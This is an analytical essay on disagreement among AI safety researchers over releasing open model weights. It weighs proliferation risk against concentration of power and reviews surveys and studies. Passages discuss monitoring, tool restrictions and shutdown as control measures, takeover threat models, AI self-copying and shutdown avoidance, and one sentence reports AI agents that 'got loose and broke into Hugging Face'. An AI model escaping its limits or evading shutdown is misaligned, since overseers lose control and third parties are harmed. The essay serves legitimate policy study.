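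The argument works only if no milder response would be enough and governments would not build the surveillance anyway. The forum post that criticises Amodei on chips agrees that nobody has offered a plan for dangerous open models other than something like global surveillance. But it opposes regulating open models today, because they are one of the few checks on the power of others, and calls for people to look for alternatives while the risks are still moderate.

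### Safeguards that someone will switch off

The most general argument for limits concerns loss of control. Researchers do not know how to guarantee that a very capable AI system shares its makers' aims, so they plan to monitor what it does, restrict the tools it can use and shut it down if it misbehaves. A company that hosts its own model can apply these precautions to every copy. Once the weights are public, each person who runs the model decides whether to use them, and some will not, because they cost money or are inconvenient. If one uncontrolled copy could do enormous damage, it is not enough for most people to take the precautions.

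The more organisations run a model, the less likely it is that all of them will keep the precautions on, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If five companies each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping them on, the chance that all five do is about 95 per cent. If 10,000 organisations run an open model and each has a 99.9 per cent chance, the chance that all of them do is about one in 22,000, even though each is more careful than the companies.

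This argument doesn't establish how much damage the careless copy would do. Current open models seem unable to take over anything, so the argument is about future ones, and its supporters need not object to Kimi K3 itself. The argument also applies to some extent to closed models, because a single reckless company can skip the precautions too.

Many of the defences Amodei proposes in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* depend on a host controlling the model. Only a host can ensure that nobody removes the values instilled in training, that separate programs block answers about biological weapons, and that customers can be refused. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* criticises the essay, which runs to nearly 20,000 words, for never mentioning open models. The critic had made the same complaint to Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario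 *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo replied, without much confidence, that closed models would be too far ahead for open ones to matter. In 2028 a minor laboratory might publish a model as good as the best of early 2027, but by then an "army of superintelligences" with access to American intelligence data would probably discover any terrorist group that used it. The writer doubts that any country could set up surveillance on that scale within two years, or impose it on the rest of the world. Kokotajlo's scenario should also worry anyone who fears concentrated power, because it relies on whoever commands the superintelligences being able to see what everyone is doing.

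The programmer antirez, who believes that AI may soon be very dangerous, raised a different objection, telling Amodei that open weights are the mildest of its risks. Antirez thinks the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory while staff test a new model, much as OpenAI's agents got loose and broke into Hugging Face. Antirez may well be right about that. But Sam Altman says OpenAI has permanently deactivated that model, and Artzi observes that Hugging Face had a liable party to turn to.

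### Checks on those who hold the models

Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, worries about releasing the strongest models, but also about who will control them if the public cannot have them. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that open weights speed up research, including his own group's work on safety, and have a positive political effect because they share power, but that they also create risks.

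Bengio spoke more sharply about closed models after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure" for everyone else. Businesses and governments outside the chosen group were asking for access to protect their own systems. His complaint is about who made the decision, and he does not ask Anthropic to publish the weights. He also objects to two governments having control, since the rest of the world would then depend on them as it does on oil producers. In late November, he was still warning that society is unprepared, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

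Bengio proposes sharing the decisions among many countries. That would restrain a company, and perhaps a single powerful state, if the countries without leading AI companies had a real vote. No such body can yet overrule the US or Chinese government, and a committee of governments might take months to act on a software flaw that needs fixing in days.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants to prevent anyone from having the most dangerous systems. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) combines several of the group's proposals into Plan A, a worldwide pause that would ideally last decades while researchers learn to align AI. If the pause held, no company or ruler could use superintelligence against everyone else. The remaining worry is the power of whoever enforces the pause. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that enforcement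 would fall mainly on specialised AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about 40,000 dollars, so inspectors would have no interest in phones and laptops. Linking hundreds of smaller chips would not be an easy way around the rule, because they work together so slowly.

In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a more detailed plan for halting dangerous AI. Its measures include limits on releasing powerful open-weight models, access through supervised interfaces, and models that run only on certain hardware. Auditors would work inside AI companies, the law would protect whistleblowers, and governments could use espionage to find out what companies were doing. These measures would make it hard for a company to hide a dangerous project, but they would do much less to protect ordinary people from the governments doing the spying.

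In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation with five elements, including independent audits, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They could notice a secret model or an attempt to give a model a hidden loyalty, which no one outside a closed company can do. But a government that took over the company could remove them.

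### Buterin and the trusted few

At the end of November, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticized a different plan, Alexander's Plan C, which is a fallback if a global pause fails. Under Plan C, the AI companies most serious about alignment build as large a lead as they can. When they are close to superintelligence, they pause together, use the lead to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin (2026) argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is functionally the same as openly nationalistic racing, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and should get there first.

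Buterin's objection to Plan C is partly moral. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and Plan C fails this test because every group considers itself the good one. If several laboratories adopted it, each would treat the others' progress as a threat. The plan also assumes that researchers can align a superintelligence and that the leader can stay in control of it while rivals catch up, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

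Alexander replied that Buterin had mistaken a last resort for a first choice. In the reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says his first choice is a mutual pause agreed to by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that these companies might fail to agree.

None of this settles whether companies should publish weights, and people combine their views on open weights and Plan C in different ways. Alexander defends Plan C but tolerates open models. Buterin opposes Plan C and sympathises with the laboratories that publish weights. Mowshowitz wants limits on open weights and also rejects Plan C, which is consistent because limits on release do not require anyone to speed up AI development. His *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) argues that people who are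 helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop.

Limits on open models would still lengthen the lead of closed companies, and Plan C needs that lead. Amodei denies that his strategy is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI, and says he wants to set an example that other companies will copy. But he admits that this works best for a company at the front, and that being at the front speeds up the whole field. He also insists on staying ahead of authoritarian states, so Buterin's objection partly applies to him.

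Buterin would spread power by other means as well as open weights. He favours giving many people AI tools for defence, along with cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions so that no single organisation held them all. Someone who wants limits on release could accept this, because the public would not have the weights. Dividing the weights would probably make the model slower to run, and any jurisdiction whose share the others could not replace could stop the model for everyone.

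## Whether weighting or factual disagreement divides the camps

One explanation of the dispute is that permissive and restrictive researchers hold roughly the same beliefs about what an open release does but give different weights to proliferation risk and power concentration. This explanation works only if the weights differ enough for one camp to support a release that the other opposes.

Some people do seem to fit the weighting explanation. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons, and grants that centralising access "can seem reasonable" to anyone who takes this seriously, but still objects to a handful of companies deciding who can work at the frontier. Konwinski therefore seems to share the restrictive camp's view of the facts but care more about concentration of power. However, Konwinski also rejects openness at all costs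 and asks for a public research commons, so any difference in weighting has not led to the opposite conclusion.

Asawa and Gonzalez describe the dispute in almost the opposite way. They see people who share goals, including democratic accountability and avoiding catastrophe, but reach very different conclusions because they disagree about whether the dangers are real or "fearmongering". This describes the wider industry better than the safety community, where permissive researchers such as Ryan Greenblatt take the dangers very seriously.

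### Which facts the camps share

Both camps accept that nobody can recall published weights and that users can strip out a model's safeguards. They also largely agree on how to measure the harm. The January 2025 edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* found a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already available. That agreement does not settle how large the added risk is.

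Authors who favor restricting open weights often accept their main benefits too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that publishing weights has clear benefits and can advance safety research. But it argues that it would be irresponsible to publish a model that could create weapons of mass destruction, such as one with the skills of an expert virologist. It also warns that improvements after release can make a model much more capable than its tests suggested.

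Greenblatt accepts nearly the same danger but reaches the opposite verdict because he also believes that open models probably lower the risk of an AI takeover by helping outside safety researchers. He says he would oppose the release of such models without that belief. The two verdicts can therefore differ even if both sides care equally about pandemics and takeovers, so the disagreement supports the weighting explanation less strongly than it first appears to.

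The camps also disagree about whether open release has good substitutes. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) supports spreading AI's benefits widely and democratically, but argues that staged release, access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight could achieve some of this with less risk. It adds that highly capable models may become safe to publish as society grows more resilient. Someone who cares just as much about democracy, but expects companies or governments to withdraw those substitutes when they become inconvenient, will see more value in published weights.

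### The exchange of 2023

The best evidence for the weighting explanation is a dispute about a white paper on AI regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, an authority to enforce them, and possibly licences for companies that develop or deploy such models. That July, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that such rules would concentrate power so severely that they might destroy society. The two sides met that summer in GovAI's *Webinar* on the white paper, where Howard and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face joined two of its lead authors, Markus Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe.

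Howard reasoned that nobody can make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse, any more than a computer or a pen. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to give people a narrow service instead of the model itself. But those who still have the full model gain a huge advantage, since they can retrain it, study it and use it to build a better one. Everyone else who wants power will try to steal the model, train another or get a job where the model is. A licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology, and so might become the most powerful group in the world.

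*Frontier AI Regulation* had already conceded much of this. It warned that licences could centralise power in the companies that held them, that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to restrict AI, and that industry could capture the regulator. It proposed remedies, such as public support for wide access to low-risk systems and powers to stop companies from abusing market dominance. It nonetheless concluded that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". Both sides listed much the same dangers but reached opposite conclusions, as the weighting explanation would predict.

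However, their estimates differed. *Frontier AI Regulation* also lists the assumptions its case depends on, including that training a highly capable model will continue to require resources few people have. It says that if millions of people could train one, governments might do better to regulate how people use models and to protect against dangerous uses.

Howard believed that something close to this was already true. He estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. He thought others could steal a model, and gamers could pool their graphics cards to train one, as volunteers had pooled their computers for scientific projects such as Folding@Home. He therefore wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI, not its development. So the two sides disagreed about whether training would become widely affordable,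 but agreed on what should follow if it did.

Events since then have partly supported each side. Companies with large data centres still lead at the frontier, as the white paper assumed, but Moonshot has shown that a much less wealthy company can stay within months of them. Howard told readers "We have time", citing a forecast that gave transformative artificial general intelligence less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. With AI already speeding up research at Anthropic, that forecast looks far too low. The white paper had called the pace of development very difficult to predict.

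The two sides also disagreed about what to do under uncertainty. Howard cited the medical rule to do no harm, arguing that bad regulation might be impossible to undo, whereas the white paper warned against acting too late. They differed over who has to prove the case, and two people can differ on that even if they weigh pandemics and tyranny identically.

Some of Howard's argument concerns values. He compares giving everyone access to powerful AI with giving everyone an education and the vote, and asks readers to accept the risk of trusting society at large. Someone who sees AI that way might accept a good deal of extra danger to keep it open. But Howard does not say that he would, because he expects openness to make people safer. He thinks most people would use powerful models to create and to protect, and that experts everywhere could help find and counter threats. Since he denies that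 there is a trade-off, readers can learn little from his argument about how much safety he would give up for openness.

Howard was also a critic of the safety community, and the dispute was about regulation in general as well as open weights, so it is weaker evidence about how safety researchers disagree with one another.

### Greenblatt, Amodei and the missing weights

If the camps were divided by how they weigh the two risks, the people most worried about concentrated power should be the most permissive about open releases. Greenblatt and Amodei do not fit this pattern. Greenblatt tolerates open releases mainly because of takeover risk, and concentrated power plays only a small part in his argument. Amodei wants limits, although his greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will gain permanent superiority through AI, which is a form of concentrated power.

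Amodei's position makes sense given his belief that publishing weights does little to change who has the most computing power. Under the break-even rule, he could care ten times as much about dictatorship and still have almost no more reason to support open weights.

The table compares six people's main factual beliefs, the weights they state and their verdicts on releases near the frontier.

| Person | Factual beliefs that matter most | Weight given to each risk | Verdict |
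|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Release could cause many deaths from biological weapons, but probably makes an AI takeover less likely | Compares risks by expected deaths; states no weight for concentrated power | Tolerates releases until models speed up AI research significantly |
| Alexander | Open models trail by about six months; early disasters will be small enough to learn from | Not stated; values people's independence from AI companies | Neutral, but expects open weights to end eventually |
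| Kokotajlo | Companies and states will race anyway; secrecy would leave a few people in charge | Not stated; says he once took concentration too lightly | Wide access for researchers, but no public weights |
| Amodei | Computing power decides who leads; defence against biological attack takes years | Ranks a dominant autocracy above misuse; gives no ratio | Mandatory tests for capable models, which could block some releases |
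| Mowshowitz | AI will gain dangerous abilities that nobody has prepared for; unrestricted release could lead to mass surveillance | Not stated | Tighter limits than Amodei wants |
| Howard | Weights will leak anyway; most users will help to protect others | Not stated; treats wide access as a democratic good | Open release, with rules on how people use models |

None of the six people in the table says how much extra risk of a pandemic they would accept to reduce the risk of a dictatorship. Greenblatt comes closest to calculating this, but he compares pandemic deaths with takeover deaths. The six may still weigh the risks differently, since people can hold strong values without putting numbers on them. But their factual beliefs alone can explain most of their verdicts. Values may matter more for the verdicts of Alexander, who would like people to be able to own their AI, and Howard.

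### Why people changed their minds

People who change their minds help show whether the camps disagree about facts or about weighting, because their basic values have probably changed less than their information. Alexander, for example, opposed OpenAI's 2016 plan, but he explains in an Astral Codex Ten footnote that he worries less now because people who download a model turned out to be able to use it but not improve on it.

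Alexander became less worried after learning something about how AI works. Nothing in the footnote suggests that he came to care more about freedom or less about catastrophe. The same reasoning could worry him more again if AI systems learned to do AI research with modest computing power, since someone with an open model might then be able to build a better one.

Daniel Kokotajlo is harder to classify, because he says he changed both his beliefs and how seriously he takes concentrated power. In April 2025, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he wrote that he used to think openness would cause an intense race. He feared that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or was willing to use AI to seize power. He now thinks the race is happening anyway and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing even if the American public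 does not. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo also admits that he "didn't take concentration of power seriously enough as a problem." Of the six, he comes closest to reporting a change in how he weighs the risks, but he explains it by a change in what he expects people to do. He had thought that the best protection was for good people to develop powerful AI first. He now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people will be tempted to abuse their power, and he thinks there is a realistic alternative in which power never becomes so concentrated.

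He estimates that companies already keep a new capability from the public for roughly three to nine months, and he expects them to keep human-level AI secret for longer. In his scenario, a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Company leaders would have a reason to bring in the president, because a president who knew about the project would probably regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

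Kokotajlo therefore wants companies to publish the scores of their best internal models and explain to the public why they think the models are safe. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use. But he does not want terrorists to have the weights. Taking concentrated power more seriously changed his policy a great deal, but it did not lead him to support open weights, because he thinks disclosure and outside access address the danger of a secret project.

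One reader doubted that disclosure would spread power. The reader argued that whoever decides a superintelligent AI's goals will hold the power, whether the company's leaders or the president, and that the public has no reliable way to take part in the decision. Kokotajlo and this reader both fear concentrated power but disagree about what would prevent it.

Other writers have said in advance which facts would change their verdict. Greenblatt would oppose open release once models speed up AI research significantly, and *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes it for models that could create weapons of mass destruction. These statements count against the weighting explanation, though not conclusively, because people like to present their changes of mind as responses to evidence and may find a shift in values harder to notice or admit.

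### How far apart the weights would have to be

Suppose two people agree about what a release does but weigh its effects differently. One thinks a dictatorship is as bad as a catastrophic attack, and the other thinks it is five times as bad. If the release adds three units of attack risk for every unit of dictatorship risk it removes, the second person will support it and the first will not. If it adds half a unit, both will support it, and if it adds 20, both will oppose it. Their values divide them only when the added attack risk is between one and five times the dictatorship risk removed.

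That range is small compared with how uncertain the ratio is. Suppose, for illustration, that the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. It would then fall between one and five about 17 per cent of the time. If one person weighed dictatorship 100 times as heavily as the other, they would disagree because of their values half the time.

Someone who counts only people alive today and someone who counts every future generation could assign weights that differ by a factor of 100. This is the most plausible way for weights to decide the matter. But many safety researchers already give great weight to the distant future, so this gap may be smaller within the community than between the community and the public.

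### What surveys and structured studies measured

The most relevant survey, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), predates the current dispute. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to respond to 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. One statement was that companies should keep the weights of powerful models private until they can show that publishing them is "sufficiently safe".

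Forty-three respondents (84.3 per cent) agreed with this, 29 of them strongly, while seven disagreed and one neither agreed nor disagreed. Despite this large majority, only two of the other 49 statements had a higher rate of disagreement. The same number, 43, supported giving independent researchers access to deployed models. The group broadly supported both limits on open release and outside scrutiny, which Kokotajlo's proposals also combine.

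The wording makes the result hard to apply to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Respondents could agree that a company must show that a release is "sufficiently safe" but disagree about what that means. Schuett and colleagues suspected that such general wording affected the answers, and they changed the statement's original label, "no open-sourcing", to prevent misunderstanding. They did not ask for reasons, so a respondent who feared pandemics more than monopolies would have given the same answer as one who thought open release would do little against monopolies.

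Safety researchers disagree about basic facts, as *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) found in interviews with 17 experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer encountered more opposition to such views than expected. People who disagree about the main threat are likely to disagree about open weights too, because those who fear takeover will ask whether release helps alignment research and those who fear misuse will ask how it helps criminals.

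A more ambitious study tried to find out why people disagree about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The worried participants were experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields.

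The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic at 0.10 per cent. By the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent. Outside events explain part of this small convergence, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk.

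Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether testers would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

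Even so, the two groups understood each other fairly well and agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The worried group put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30. The sceptics expected events to move more slowly. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the worried group.

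The project shows that factual beliefs can remain far apart even after weeks of discussion, since the final estimates for 2100 still differed by a factor of more than 160. A difference in values would have to be enormous to have as large an effect. But the project mainly compared worried experts with sceptical forecasters, who probably disagree about AI much more than two safety researchers would. It also defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or an almost total and lasting collapse of the population or economy. A rich, permanent dictatorship would not have counted, so the study could not measure how participants weighed concentrated power.

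People who disagree about the facts do not always disagree about policy. One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. Someone who considers even the lower risk unacceptable may want the same thing from governments whichever estimate is right.

No published study appears to have measured how much of the disagreement about open weights is factual and how much comes from weighing the risks differently. A study could ask safety researchers to estimate how a particular release would affect each risk, ask separately how they would trade one risk against the other, and then swap the two camps' estimates to see whether their conclusions change.

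In an invented example, researcher A thinks a release would add 0.2 percentage points of catastrophe risk and remove 0.1 points of dictatorship risk, and weighs dictatorship three times as heavily as catastrophe. A supports release because the weighted benefit, 0.3, is more than the added risk of 0.2. Researcher B agrees about the catastrophe risk but thinks the release would remove only 0.01 points of dictatorship risk, and weighs dictatorship two and a half times as heavily as catastrophe. B opposes release because the weighted benefit is only 0.025. If B adopted A's weight, the benefit would rise only to 0.03, and B would still oppose release. If B instead adopted A's factual estimates, it would rise to 0.25, and B would support release. Swapping weights and estimates in this way between many pairs of real researchers would show how often each kind of difference determines whether they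 support release.

### Trust, tactics and employers

Trust in whoever would control closed models may matter more than either general values or beliefs about AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes regulation as moving power from private companies to governments that answer to the public. Howard expects people who crave wealth and power to seek jobs in the companies and agencies that control the models. Asawa and Gonzalez think it is naive to take AI companies' advice about safety rules at face value, because the companies have the most to gain from those rules. If two researchers agree about how dangerous a model is, the one who trusts the regulator more will be more willing to restrict it.

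Trust is largely a prediction about how people will behave, so it belongs with the factual disagreements. But evidence rarely settles disagreements about trust. A trusting person can read the June 2026 order against Anthropic as a sensible precaution, while a distrustful person can read it as proof that officials will abuse such powers. People do revise such judgements, as Kokotajlo did, though he changed his mind by thinking through how a secret project would unfold.

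Some of the permissive camp's disagreement with the restrictive camp is about tactics. Alexander argues that fighting supporters of open weights now "would burn 100% of our political capital and goodwill and still fail". Since he expects a ban eventually, he might agree with a restrictive researcher about where policy should end up and disagree only about whether to campaign for it. Greenblatt gives similar advice, but because he thinks the releases are probably beneficial overall. A popular way to restrict open models that took little political capital might therefore win over Alexander but not Greenblatt, though both count as permissive.

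Employers' interests could divide the camps as well. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* cites a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which found that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4 per cent of the revenue. On those figures, closed models bring in roughly 12 times as much for the same amount of work, so companies that sell access to them have a strong reason to notice the dangers of open models. Companies that support openness have interests too. Artzi points out that Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models and data, and suspects that other companies signed letters supporting openness because of their technological position or public relations strategy.

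These interests are better evidence about companies than about individual researchers. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, the 25 respondents from AI companies supported the proposed safety practices more strongly, on average, than the 13 from universities or the 13 from civil society. But the groups did not differ significantly on any single statement, including the one about open-sourcing. With so few people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, it gives no sign that hostility to open release in 2023 was confined to people whose employers sold closed models.

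### Whether values shape the facts people accept

Factual disagreements may also be harder to separate from differences in weighting than the three premises imply. Values can influence which factual claims a person finds convincing. For example, someone who hates the idea of a licensing board may be quicker to believe that licensing would fail. If so, an argument that appears to be about evidence may be about values, and new evidence will change fewer minds than it should.

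Howard's essay gives some reason to suspect this. He believes that nobody can stop models from spreading, that most people would use them for good, that very powerful AI is probably far off, that hardening laboratories would be easier than policing computers, and that regulation would make society less safe. These are largely separate questions, yet every answer favours openness. If each were equally likely to go either way, all five would favour openness about one time in 32. Amodei's beliefs consistently favour the other side. He thinks that openness does little to spread power, that biology favours attackers, and that even the Chinese government might accept testing.

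The pattern has a more innocent explanation, since people who write to defend a policy naturally choose the facts that support it. But some writers make claims that hurt their case. Greenblatt expects the policy he tolerates to cause many deaths, and *Frontier AI Regulation* lists ways its own proposal could backfire. Such claims deserve more trust because the writers had no reason to want them to be true.

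Rosenberg and colleagues found another way that deeper attitudes can influence factual beliefs. Their sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants trusted such arguments more and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for less intelligent ones. In the debate over open weights, both the fear that restricting models will end in dictatorship and the hope that publishing them will help researchers prevent a takeover also depend on long chains of uncertain steps. A person's general attitude to such reasoning could determine which of these they believe before they see evidence about any particular model.

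For both groups in the study, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier reason is that participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new information, though some may simply follow their group. In a small, closely connected community like AI safety, either habit could lead the two camps to accept different facts, even if they began with the same values.
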